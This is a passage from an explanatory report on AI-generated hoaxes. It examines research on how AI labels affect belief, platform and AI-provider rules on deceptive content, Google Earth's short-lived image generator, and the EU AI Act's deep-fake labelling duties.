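An "AI-generated" label on a fake video of a bridge collapse would leave the same doubt. Television news often uses computer animation to show how a real accident happened, so a viewer could see the label and still believe the bridge had fallen.

A case in China's Hunan province shows why police worry about such videos. On 26 April 2026, a man surnamed Ma posted an AI-made video of the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon breaking and tourists falling from it. His caption suggested that people were safer at home. The May holiday was days away, and worried tourists and local residents phoned the site to ask whether the bridge had collapsed, according to 视界网's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026). Police took criminal measures against Ma. Their account does not mention an AI label.

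In November, the Ministry of Public Security included Ma's video in a list of ten AI rumour cases, which 华龙网's *公安部网安局公布2026年度使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言10起典型案例* (2026) reprints with the relevant laws. Those laws punish people who disturb public order by inventing disasters, epidemics or other dangers, and the reprinted passages make no exception for posts with an AI label. None of the ten cases involves a false but harmless claim about an everyday scene, like the rabbit caption. The others include a flooded night market, poisonous artificial rice and a norovirus outbreak.

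### How labels change what people believe

The most informative experiment on labelled pictures tested true and false claims separately. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 imitation social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked whether they believed each post's main claim. Half the claims were true. AI-generated pictures accompanied half of the true claims and half of the false ones, and real photographs accompanied the rest.

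The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One saw no labels. Another saw the words "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI picture. For the last group, a third of the labels were wrong, so some AI pictures had no label and some real photographs had one. The researchers told both groups that saw labels that the platform used a system to mark pictures that might be AI-generated.

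When a false claim came with an AI picture, people rejected it 84.9% of the time if the picture had a label and 82.1% if it did not. The label therefore stopped about three in every 100 people who saw such a post from believing it. The table adds estimates for the other kinds of post, calculated from the paper's odds ratios. These estimates compare the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

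| Picture and claim | An example with rabbits | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI picture, false claim | Invented rabbits, "in my garden last night" | About 3 points up |
| AI picture, true claim | An AI illustration of a real visit by rabbits | About 5 points down |
| Real photograph, false claim | A neighbour's rabbits, "in my garden last night" | About 3 points down |
| Real photograph, true claim | Real rabbits, correctly described | No clear change |

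Participants seem to have treated labelled posts as false and unlabelled ones as true. Overall, the groups that saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Whether labels help in a real feed therefore depends on its mix of posts. On these estimates, in a feed with equal numbers of false posts with AI pictures and false posts with real photographs, labels would reduce belief in the first kind about as much as they increased belief in the second. That doesn't count the true posts that people wrongly disbelieved.

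The benefit could be larger for a clip like the rabbits. Participants knew their task was to find false claims, and they already rejected most of the false posts with AI pictures, so a label had little left to correct. Their other knowledge also mattered, since one true post used an AI picture of Lady Gaga to report that she would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*, which a fan could know without the picture. But the rabbit clip is the only evidence that anything happened, so a viewer who learns that AI made it has no reason left to believe the story.

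Similar side effects appear with other media. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings about deepfake videos made people more sceptical of authentic videos as well, because viewers could not tell which were which. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment with a sample drawn to represent British adults. Half read an article labelled as AI-generated, and half read the same article without the label. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. The sample is better than the volunteer panels that most such studies use, but an experiment with an article is weak evidence of how people would respond to a label on a video of rabbits.

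No published experiment appears to have randomly added labels to harmless everyday hoaxes and measured whether viewers still believed them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues included lifestyle news, but they took their posts mainly from fact-checking sites and did not report a separate result for trivial posts.

*PaperTok* (2026) studied harmless, short AI-made videos that explain scientific research. Of 100 ordinary viewers, 36 said that knowing the videos were AI-made had lowered their trust, and 55 said it had made no difference. Of 18 researchers, 12 reported less trust. These results are self-reported, and there was no comparison group that went without a disclosure. People also have more reason to care about accuracy in a science video than in a joke.

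### When only some fakes have labels

Labels can make the unlabelled content around them more believable. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect and first found it with warnings on false news. People who saw warnings on some stories assumed the rest had passed a check. The effect persists when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

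Some of that extra confidence is justified. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 clips are fake and a platform labels a third of the fakes. That leaves 700 real clips and 200 fakes without a label, so an unlabelled clip is 78% likely to be real, compared with 70% if the platform labelled nothing. A viewer who assumes that the platform catches every fake will be 100% sure the clip is real, which is 22 percentage points too high.

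A labelling rate of one in three is realistic. LeeYouk cites an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in a sample of high-risk content.

Better labelling narrows the gap but also makes each remaining fake more convincing. If the platform labelled 90% of the fakes, an unlabelled clip would be 96% likely to be real, and viewers would be right to trust it. A hoaxer who avoided the label would then benefit from the trust created by everyone else's honesty. That hardly matters for a rabbit video, but viewers would also trust an unlabelled fake of a flood.

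### Whether labels stop people sharing

Wittenberg and colleagues found that both process-based and harm-based labels reduced belief in misleading posts. A plain AI label had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with a post. A harm-based label, alone or combined with an AI label, discouraged sharing more strongly. All the posts were misleading, so the experiment did not test how the labels would affect honest ones.

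Results on engagement conflict. Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs and found that none changed how much people said they would engage with a post. But *Drowning in AI Slop* cites two studies from 2026 in which engagement fell when content carried an AI label. The effect may depend on the content, the label and whether researchers observed behaviour or asked about intentions.

A label on a harmless hoax works if people who share the clip also say that it's AI-generated. Reducing sharing is the wrong goal, because someone who sends the rabbit clip to the family chat as "this brilliant AI video" misleads nobody. Share counts therefore can't show whether a label has worked.

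Viewers' confidence in their ability to spot fakes may matter more than the label. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), 1,058 Americans each watched 18 short videos about health, the environment and entertainment, half of them AI-made. They predicted how many they would identify correctly, judged each one, and rated how likely they were to share it. Overconfidence in spotting AI was associated with intentions to share. The study did not test labels, but viewers who are sure they can recognise a fake have little reason to open a menu to check for a label, so a label placed there may miss the people most likely to spread the clip.

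### Why posters keep quiet

A poster who admits to using AI can expect to lose some trust. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, using methods they had committed to in advance, and found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, explains that people saw AI use as less legitimate, and that trust fell whether or not they had already suspected it. LeeYouk notes that trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a law that makes everyone disclose would not necessarily prevent the loss.

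People also think less of the work itself when they believe AI made it. Dibia cites a study in which 565 participants judged identical paintings. Those who believed AI had made a painting liked it less and found it less beautiful, novel and meaningful than those who believed a person had. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that, without labels, people tend to assume a human artist made the pictures they like, whoever made them. Someone who posts a charming AI picture without saying how it was made may therefore get credit for taking or painting it.

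Whether an AI label lowers trust seems to depend on the content around it. Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and described some as AI-written. The description lowered trust only when participants thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, and social media feeds also mix human and AI content.

This penalty and the implied truth effect both discourage posters from labelling their clips. Those who add a label lose trust, while those who leave it off benefit from viewers who assume that unlabelled clips are real.

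Labels may harm jokes less than other content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five focus groups with 18 people in total. Half of the participants said that a label would generally make them see content more negatively, but participants also mentioned humour and art as areas where AI could make a good impression. A creator of openly absurd rabbit videos might lose nothing by disclosing that they are AI-generated. Creators are most tempted not to disclose when a clip is funny only if viewers believe it is real.

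People can suspect that a post was made with AI even when the poster says nothing about it. Dibia analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Some reviews in every category accused the author of using AI, including 5.7% of those for gardening books. Some reviewers cited real evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing. A person who posts a genuine clip of odd animal behaviour can face the same accusation.

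### Giving credit instead of a warning

LeeYouk's November 2026 study examined whether disclosure could improve a poster's reputation. It tested an imitation social feed in which creators could explain which AI technique they had used and why, attach the original picture, summarise their prompt and mark the parts AI had changed. Viewers could open this history. Each creator's profile also showed how many of their posts involved AI and how many of those they had disclosed, so that creators could build a record of honesty.

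Fifteen creators each uploaded three pictures related to the conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers judged nine posts on the same subject. Eleven of the creators thought the effort of disclosing added credibility, and 14 of the viewers said a creator's profile influenced their trust. But eight creators said such detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI.

In 26 of the 135 judgements, viewers gave the disclosure a high score and the picture's authenticity a low one. A good label on a hoax should have this effect, because the poster gets credit for honesty and the viewer isn't fooled. For the rabbit clip, the history might read "whole scene generated, for fun".

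The study is too small to show that crediting would overcome the penalty in ordinary life. It did not compare the system with a plain "AI-generated" label, and people who know researchers are studying disclosure may value it more than usual. Viewers also have much stronger reasons to look into a post's history when it shows war than when it shows rabbits.

The creators' records also contained mistakes. Creators given the same picture and the same description of how AI had been used chose different techniques from the menu, and one selected "audio cleanup" for three still pictures. Nine attached a supposed source image to a picture that had come without one. If honest people make these errors in a supervised test, people posting in a hurry will make more, so a platform would need to check the details before treating them as evidence of good character.

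More explanation does not reliably win more trust, either. LeeYouk cites research in which detailed disclosures in news led readers to check sources more often but reduced trust and subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred the detail. The stated reason for using AI makes some difference. Li and Lu found that people responded better to an AI-generated news picture when the publisher said the picture protected somebody's privacy than when it said the picture saved money, but they still trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph.

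### Labels that people overlook

Viewers can mistake a generated clip for real footage even when a visible mark is on screen throughout. In June 2025, an eight-second video appeared to show a television reporter in Mexico City watching a motorcyclist fall into a flooded pothole. The logo of Veo, Google's video generator, was in the bottom right corner, yet many people took the clip for real news, according to Annie Lab's *False* (2025). Viewers may have taken the logo for a channel's, since news broadcasts normally have one in the corner, and the name would not tell someone who had never heard of Veo that the clip was generated.

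In July 2026, a video of a bus hanging off the Nansha Bridge in southern China needed an official denial even though a watermark in the corner named the AI tool Doubao, according to a notice on the news site Qianlong. A label in the text below a clip can fail too. Lead Stories had to debunk a 2025 video of a woman dropping a rock on a glass bridge, which then collapses, even though its description said that its maker had created it with AI for entertainment.

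A prominent label in plain words should work better than a brand name. Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs that varied in wording, colour, icons, position and detail. All ten led people to think that AI had made or edited the content, though the design affected how much they trusted the label. The participants were looking at posts for a study, however, and someone scrolling casually may not notice a label that worked there.

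LeeYouk's feed has a setting that blurs the AI-made parts of a picture and puts the creator's explanation on top, which makes the label almost impossible to miss. Viewers can choose to remove the blur. This could suit a fake picture of an air strike. On a clip made entirely by AI, though, the blur would cover the whole scene, which is out of proportion to the harm of a false belief about rabbits.

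### Labels that disappear when people repost

People who repost a clip often leave out its disclosure. In November 2024, a Chinese user posted a video of AI-generated images and disclosed their origin. The same images later circulated as pictures of earthquake victims, according to Newsgd.

LeeYouk puts the explanation inside the picture that people share. By default, it sends out the blurred version with the creator's words on it and restricts screenshots of the clear version. The person sharing can turn this off, and anyone can photograph the screen with another phone. The design would mainly help with careless reposting, which may be how many harmless hoaxes spread. The study did not follow pictures after they left the test feed, so it doesn't show how often the explanation would stay with them.

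### Labels on real photographs

A wrong label can make people suspect an honest poster of a hoax. LeeYouk tested the detector behind the feed on 400 pictures. The detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the real pictures and missed 46% of those that AI had made or edited.

Twelve of the 15 viewers nevertheless believed the system could identify AI content accurately. LeeYouk had shown them only AI pictures that the detector caught, so they never saw it miss one. The feed displayed the detector's measured accuracy, but one viewer who did not understand the methods still said the detector seemed "very confident". Publishing an error rate may not be enough to stop people relying on a label.

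In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the group that saw some wrong labels kept using labels to judge AI pictures. Wrong labels made no clear difference to how people judged real photographs, but each person saw only four, too few to rule out a modest effect. Focus group members thought they would lose confidence in labels after seeing mistakes. Some would tolerate an occasional error, and others none.

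Participants also thought that the harm depended on the picture. A false label on a historic photograph could make people doubt that the event took place. One participant who had seen a wrongly labelled video of someone dancing expected no consequences. One group wanted creators to be able to appeal. If a real coyote clip were wrongly labelled, an appeal might get the label corrected, though probably after most viewers had moved on.

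### When everything has a label

Most of the focus group participants wanted platforms to label all AI-generated pictures. One said they cared only about pictures of politicians and world events, not those of a dog, a pie or a car. But the groups found it hard to separate harmless pictures from harmful ones, and feared that labelling only some would mislead people about the rest.

Labelling every clip that AI has touched can make the label less informative. Suppose that AI invented 300 of 1,000 clips and slightly improved 400 real ones, perhaps by reducing noise. If all 700 carry the same label, only 43% of the labelled clips show invented scenes. A viewer who learns that most labelled clips are real may ignore the label on the rabbit clip.

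Creators also dislike this vagueness. One who made financial news posts told LeeYouk that a general AI label might make people scroll past because they thought AI had made the whole post, when it had only extended a picture to fit the page. Some focus group members suggested separate labels such as "edited with AI" and "enhanced with AI", although one worried that the system would become too complicated. The mistakes people made in LeeYouk's study suggest that two or three broad categories would work better than a long list.

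None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people stop noticing labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants typically finished in ten minutes, while a regular TikTok user could see thousands of labels in a year. To measure this effect, a platform could randomly assign some users to see labels on every AI-assisted clip and others to see them only on wholly invented scenes, then test after several months which group still recognized invented scenes as fake.

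## The rules of AI companies and social platforms

Someone who makes the rabbit clip and posts it as security footage has to follow at least two sets of rules, and the clip can comply with one set while breaking the other. The AI provider's terms limit what customers may do with its tools, and the platform's rules set out what a poster must disclose.

### Whether providers ban deception itself

A provider could ban all deception, only harmful deception, or only particular kinds, such as impersonation and election interference. OpenAI, Google and Midjourney all have policies worded broadly enough to cover a harmless joke.

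OpenAI's general ban on deception covers "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and makes no exception for jokes. A separate rule forbids using a person's photorealistic likeness without consent in ways that could confuse others about whether it is authentic. That rule would cover the image of the Pope in a puffer jacket but not the rabbit clip, which shows nobody's likeness.

OpenAI puts the general ban under the heading "Empower people" and justifies it by saying that people should be able to make decisions about their lives. A fake that persuades someone to send money or stay away from a polling station interferes with such a decision. A sister who believes in the rabbits until supper has lost very little control over her life, so OpenAI's reason supports a narrower rule than the one it wrote. Users who break the rules can lose access to its services, though they can appeal. OpenAI's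 *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the latest revision, lists changes on subjects such as training rival models and protecting children, but none on deception.

Google last modified its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on 17 December 2024. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, captured the wording in July 2026. Google forbids "misinformation, misrepresentation, or misleading activities", including frauds, scams and "other deceptive actions". It also forbids users to claim, in order to deceive, that generated content "was created solely by a human". Someone who passes off a generated landscape as their own painting breaks that rule. The rabbit caption fits that rule less well because it credits a security camera, but the ban on deceptive actions would still cover it.

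Google's rule on misinformation is narrower, covering health, governance and democratic processes, according to Search Engine Journal. The publication also reports that Google may make exceptions to some restrictions for educational, documentary, scientific, artistic or journalistic uses, and for other uses whose benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harm. Boris Eldagsen could have appealed to the artistic exception when he entered his AI portrait in a photography competition. The rabbit account would have a weaker case, unless Google treats humor as an artistic use.

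Midjourney forbids users to make images in an attempt to "deceive or defraud anyone", as ConductAtlas quotes its rules. It also bans images meant to spread misinformation or influence elections. Because an attempt is enough, a prank picture meant to fool a sister breaks the rule even if she sees through it at once. The Pope hoax, however, could have happened without anyone breaking the rule. Pablo Xavier did not break it, since he made the pictures for fun and they appeared on a forum for Midjourney images. Nor did the rule apply to Leonardo Alpuche, who tweeted one without stating its origin but had not generated it.

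Broad bans let a company act against a deception that nobody foresaw, such as the homeless-man prank in its first week, but users can't tell from the text which jokes the company objects to. Read literally, OpenAI's rule also forbids using ChatGPT to write the message that lures a friend to a surprise party.

Companies have faced more outside pressure over pictures of real people. Wu and colleagues report that Canada's privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that xAI and X Corp. had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes. The companies promised quarterly reports and annual independent audits. Consent is a useful test for such pictures, but it doesn't apply to a scene with no people in it.

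### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's instructions to its models are more permissive than its rules for users. The instructions that no user can override mostly concern serious matters such as catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking. Most of the others are defaults that users can change.

In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if they would give the same help to someone else. When the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, models should usually assume good intentions and comply. For example, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who wants to know how much explosive to buy.

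By this standard, a model should make the rabbits for a user who gives no purpose. It should probably also make them for the user who wants to fool a sister, because a family joke isn't illicit. It could refuse a user who wants a picture of an intruder to make a relative call the police, since wasting police time is an offence in many places.

OpenAI also told models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. A model therefore may not screen users by asking what a realistic picture is for, though it could still ask so that it can make a better picture.

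Adding a lecture on misinformation to every realistic picture would also fit badly with OpenAI's approach. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and an answer that dwells on whether the business is ethical counts as a bad one. A single line suggesting that the user tell their sister afterwards is easier to defend, since it helps with the joke.

OpenAI says it treats users and models differently because many breaches of its usage policies, such as spamming, depend on what people do with content after a model has produced it. The model has no information about that later use, so the company handles such breaches mainly through other parts of its system. In practice, someone who fools a sister with a generated picture of rabbits breaks the written rule, but the model still produces the picture and OpenAI probably never contacts the user.

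On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, organising it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The new emphasis on honesty need not make models refuse requests for the rabbits, because a model that makes a picture on request has not lied to its user. But the revision also changed some defaults, so the 2025 wording is better evidence of OpenAI's reasoning than of its current instructions.

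The table applies each company's wording to the rabbits. Where a result depends on interpretation, the table takes the words literally.

| Rules | Rabbits with no stated purpose | Rabbits "to convince my sister" | Rabbits posted as security footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules for users, November 2026 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenAI's instructions to models, October 2025 | Model makes them | Model probably makes them | Model can't see the post |
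| Google's rules for users, December 2024 | Allowed | Forbidden, unless an exception applies | Forbidden, unless an exception applies |
| Midjourney's rules for users | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if the user made them to deceive |

A provider that enforced its usage rules against every small deception would have to monitor jokes between family members. If it enforces them only when a deception does harm, its actual rule is narrower than its written one, and users would be better off if it published the actual rule.

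### When YouTube requires a label

YouTube allows the rabbit hoax but requires whoever posts it to disclose that it was made with AI. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare AI content that shows a real person doing or saying something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or "generates a realistic scene that didn't actually occur". They must also declare AI-made music if it is the main focus of the video.

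YouTube requires creators to declare realistic scenes that didn't occur, even harmless ones like the rabbits. They need not declare content that couldn't mislead viewers about what happened, such as minor edits or a plainly unreal scene of a person riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. The owner of a real coyote clip could therefore sharpen it with AI and post it without declaring the edit. This avoids much of the confusion of giving invented scenes and lightly improved ones the same label.

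The clip of a young man riding an elephant off a ramp is harder to classify. The stunt is impossible, which suggests that the clip needs no label, but it looks like real footage. YouTube exempts "non-realistic" content, which could mean scenes that look unreal or scenes that couldn't happen. A cautious creator would declare the clip, since the joke depends on some viewers believing it is real.

Fiction gets no general exemption. A student who posts a horror film with photorealistic AI scenes has to declare them even if every viewer knows the story is invented. The label does the student little harm, because it doesn't remove the film or make it less frightening. But a label would have spoiled *Propaganda*, the film that Slavko Martinov passed off as North Korean, if he had made it with AI. The BBC would not have had to declare its spaghetti harvest, because people staged it by hanging real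 pasta on a tree.

YouTube's earlier rule was more lenient on harmless fakes. Most labels appeared only in the expanded description, which viewers had to open, but a more prominent label could appear in the video player for sensitive subjects such as elections, conflicts, natural disasters, finance and health (*Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*). In May 2026, YouTube dropped that distinction for photorealistic content (*Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, 2026).

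| | Earlier rule | Rule since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Any tool for creating or editing media | AI tools |
| Label on the rabbit clip | In the expanded description | Over the clip on Shorts, or below the player on longer videos |
| When YouTube adds a label itself | In some cases, to reduce the risk of harm | When it detects significant photorealistic AI use, among other cases |
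| Whether the creator can remove that label | No | Yes, in most cases |

The position of the label matters a great deal for an eight-second clip. Few people open the description, because the clip would end before they finished reading it. A label overlaid on a Short is visible to everyone who watches, though they may still overlook it.

The change also narrowed the rule in one respect, because the current wording covers only AI. Someone who made the rabbits with conventional computer graphics would apparently have had to declare them under the earlier wording but no longer has to, even though viewers would be just as mistaken.

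### YouTube's automatic labels

Since May 2026, YouTube has added a label when a creator doesn't say whether they used AI and YouTube's software detects "significant photorealistic AI use". It may also label videos that were made with its own AI tools or that have C2PA records. Automatic labels should help most when creators forget to disclose AI use in a harmless clip or don't know they have to.

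Labels are much weaker against a deliberate hoaxer. If YouTube's detection software adds a label, the creator can usually remove it by changing their disclosure answer to "No". YouTube allows this because the software makes mistakes, but it also lets a hoaxer remove a correct label. A creator can't remove the label if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools, or if an employee reviewed it and decided it needed one.

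A C2PA record can also make a label permanent. On its help page, YouTube tells creators that they can't change the label on content "containing C2PA metadata". Taken literally, that could put a permanent AI label on genuine footage from a camera that signs its files. But in its May announcement, YouTube limited the rule to records showing that AI made the whole file, which is presumably what it means.

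Users noticed several of these problems. Wu and colleagues summarise a Reddit discussion of the announcement in which people worried that YouTube would label ordinary edits as AI and miss artificial videos. They also asked how creators could appeal and whether viewers could filter out AI videos. These are the concerns of people who chose to comment, and they don't show how often the software is wrong. Neither YouTube's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate, so creators can't judge the risk of a false label and viewers can't judge how much to trust an unlabelled video.

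The rule may also change what people make. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* (2026) points out that photorealistic AI music videos get the prominent label but stylised and animated ones do not, which gives musicians a reason to avoid realism. That is a drawback for musicians who want a lifelike video. The same incentive works well for the rabbit hoax, because turning the rabbits into a cartoon to avoid the label would also end the deception.

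YouTube reserves its heavier penalties for creators who "consistently" fail to disclose AI. It may label their videos by hand, remove them, or suspend the creators from the YouTube Partner Programme, through which they earn money. Someone who posts one unlabelled rabbit clip is therefore unlikely to receive a heavy penalty, though an account that posted a new undisclosed fake every day would face a much greater risk.

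### Payment for views

A harmless fake can earn money from viewers whether or not they believe it. YouTube states that its new labels alone do not affect how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money.

Cutting pay for labelled AI videos would discourage some people from making them, but it could make matters worse by giving the remaining creators more reason to hide the AI. Suppose a labelled rabbit clip earns $100, and the same clip would earn $130 without a label because more people would believe and share it. A creator then gains $30 by hiding the AI. If YouTube halved the pay for labelled clips, the labelled clip would earn $50, and the creator would gain $80 by hiding the AI.

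YouTube's threat to suspend repeat offenders avoids that problem because it punishes only creators who hide their use of AI. How well it works depends on the chance of getting caught. In an invented example, a creator expects suspension to mean losing $500 in future earnings and puts the chance of it at 2% for each undeclared clip. The expected cost is $10, which is less than the $30 gain. At 10%, the expected cost is $50, and the creator does better by declaring the clip. Reliable detection therefore matters even when the software only adds labels that creators can remove, because it can help reviewers find the accounts that keep removing them.

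### A picture generator inside Google Earth

All these rules treat a picture much the same, whichever product someone used to make it. This became a problem for Google on 30 July 2026, when it added an AI image generator to Google Earth, its atlas of satellite and aerial pictures. Users of the web version could zoom in on a place, select "create image" and type whatever they wanted to see there. Google's Nano Banana 2 model then added the scene to the real view.

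Google suggested harmless uses, such as drawing up property plans, picturing a place a hundred years from now and showing Pompeii before the eruption, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). A "refine" button could make a scene more realistic.

Researchers and journalists immediately tried more dangerous scenes. Henk van Ess, a Dutch specialist in online research, asked for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR, whose reporters made pictures of a flooded US Capitol and of Iran's Kharg Island on fire (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). The BBC's verification team faked Russian tanks in Kyiv, and the news agency AFP faked an Islamic State training camp in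 Syria, according to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*. The Federation's writer placed a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart.

Google first defended the tool, saying that it took misinformation seriously, blocked harmful topics and put a SynthID watermark in every picture, so anyone in doubt could check with Gemini or Google Search. The next day it withdrew the feature while it worked on "stronger guardrails". It said that professionals had found good uses for the tool, but that people were sharing screenshots that appeared to break its policies.

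Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* reports that the company continued to stress that the generated pictures carried watermarks and "didn't appear in the main Google Earth experience for others to see". The second point is fair, because Google had not put fake craters on the shared map, and anyone who opened Google Earth to check a picture would still have found the real view.

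But that check could easily have failed. NPR notes that Google Earth's pictures are not always up to date, so a missing crater would not disprove a report of a bombing the day before. Investigators also compare the roads and buildings in a doubtful picture with satellite views to confirm its location. A fake made from Google's own view of a place could match that view everywhere except where it had been altered.

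The Federation of American Scientists complained that by relying on the watermark, Google had left verification to people who came across a picture casually and wouldn't bother to check it. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that people need a visible mark (*Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, 2026). But her ongoing research on AI text suggests that even visible disclaimers often fail to stop people from following bad advice.

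The critics' main objection was that the fakes were made inside Google Earth, which Van Ess called "the thing people use to check whether pictures are true". Jake Godin, of the investigative group Bellingcat, told NPR that satellite pictures had been a fairly safe way to verify events because they were hard to fake and usually came from a known company or institution. Google's spokesperson acknowledged to Hong that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world".

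Much of the harm remained hypothetical. The best-known fakes came from people who were testing the tool and said so, and none of the reports by NPR, Axios and The Next Web describes anyone acting on one. One popular X account that follows military news declared "immediate, catastrophic damage to the credibility of satellite imagery", but nobody had measured any such damage. People could also still make such pictures after the tool was withdrawn. Earlier in 2026, a fake satellite picture of a damaged American base in Bahrain had appeared in Iranian media, apparently made with Google Earth images and Google's AI. Godin worried that a single button would make such fakes quicker to produce and therefore more common.

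Some testers made scenes as harmless as the rabbits. Axios mentions whales added to the sea off a coast. If someone makes that picture in an ordinary image generator, viewers have little reason to treat it as a record of anything. If it comes from Google Earth, they may reasonably think a satellite photographed whales there, and a boat operator might advertise trips to see them. A doorbell-camera company would create the same problem if it put an "add rabbits" button in the app where customers review their recordings. The rabbits would look no more realistic than before, but the next person to present real footage of a burglar from that app would have a harder time convincing others it was real.

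A company therefore has good reason to set stricter rules for an image generator inside a product that people trust as a record. Those rules would also burden users less there than elsewhere. A teacher could show Pompeii before the eruption with a drawing or a picture with a large mark across it, since nobody needs to believe that a satellite photographed the city. A film-maker who needs a realistic view can use a separate generator. In an ordinary image generator, the same rules would restrict everyone with an honest use for realism.

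Keeping the generator separate also protects real pictures from false accusations. Van Ess warned that an official could dismiss a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI-generated without ever using Google's tool, as long as everyone knew the tool existed.

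## What the law requires

YouTube and Google can change their own rules, but since August 2026 European Union law has made some of the same measures compulsory. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on what their systems generate, and requires people who use AI professionally to label deep fakes visibly. It doesn't ban making or posting hoaxes.

On 2 December 2026, the EU began to prohibit AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Making such an image already harms the person it shows. For all other realistic content, including the trampoline rabbits, European lawmakers chose to require disclosure rather than ban the systems that make it.

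### What providers and professional users must do

A provider has to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text so that software can recognise them, and give people a way to check for the mark. This duty doesn't depend on realism, so a cartoon rabbit needs the mark too. It applies to any provider that offers its system in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

The duty began on 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Reed Smith, so their extension has just ended.

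Providers don't have to mark minor edits, such as sharpening a photograph, reducing noise or adjusting the colours, as long as the edit doesn't change what the picture means. A real coyote clip therefore doesn't need a mark just because its owner used a model to brighten it. The exemption may also cover some of the retouched bird photographs that misled scientists.

Under the Act, a deployer who makes a deep fake must tell viewers that AI generated or altered it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

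Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the limit is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

### What counts as a deep fake

Under the Act, AI-made or AI-altered content is a deep fake if it resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and could falsely appear authentic or truthful. Invented rabbits on an invented trampoline might seem to fall outside this definition because they don't resemble any particular rabbits.

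The European Commission closed most of that gap on 20 July 2026, when it published its guidance on a page titled *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Under the full text, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a subject counts as existing if it exists, "can plausibly exist" or could plausibly have existed. "Entities" include animals, and "events" include realistic scenes. Authenticity covers the actual behaviour of animals, so a clip of rabbits can be a deep fake because real rabbits never did what it shows.

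A company that posts the rabbit clip as an affectionate joke has still made a deep fake if the clip can mislead people about whether it is real, because the poster's intentions make no difference. The company has to consider everyone it can reasonably expect to see the clip, including children, older people and others who know little about AI, rather than assume an alert, well-informed viewer.

Realistic content may fall outside the definition of a deep fake if its expected audience doesn't take it for a record of real events. The Commission gives the example of real actors filmed in front of an AI-generated prairie. A director can use such a background without a label, however lifelike it is.

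Scenes that defy physics or biology also fall outside the definition, but only if they have no potential to mislead. The Commission's examples include dragons and elephants driving cars. The clip of a young man riding an elephant off a ramp is as hard to classify under this definition as under YouTube's rule, so a business that posted it would be wise to add a label.

This guidance isn't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and a company facing a fine could argue that "existing" doesn't mean "plausible". The Commission's best reply is that the rule is meant to prevent deception, and that an invented event can deceive people as easily as a false picture of a real one. The company could answer that lawmakers could have written "plausible" if they had wanted to cover plausible inventions.

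### Why a hidden mark is not enough

The labelling duty requires a label that viewers can notice without special software or extra steps, so a business can't satisfy it by leaving the provider's watermark in the file. The label must also reach each person by the time they first see the content, and the European Commission says that information buried under layers of menus doesn't count.

That would rule out relying on a notice that viewers have to open a menu to find, like the one Instagram gave the Cape Coral shark clip. A notice at the start of a long video may not be enough either, if people are likely to join halfway through.

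The label only has to disclose that AI generated or altered the content, not that the event never happened, so a business could probably comply and still leave some viewers thinking the rabbits were real.

### The lighter rule for art and satire

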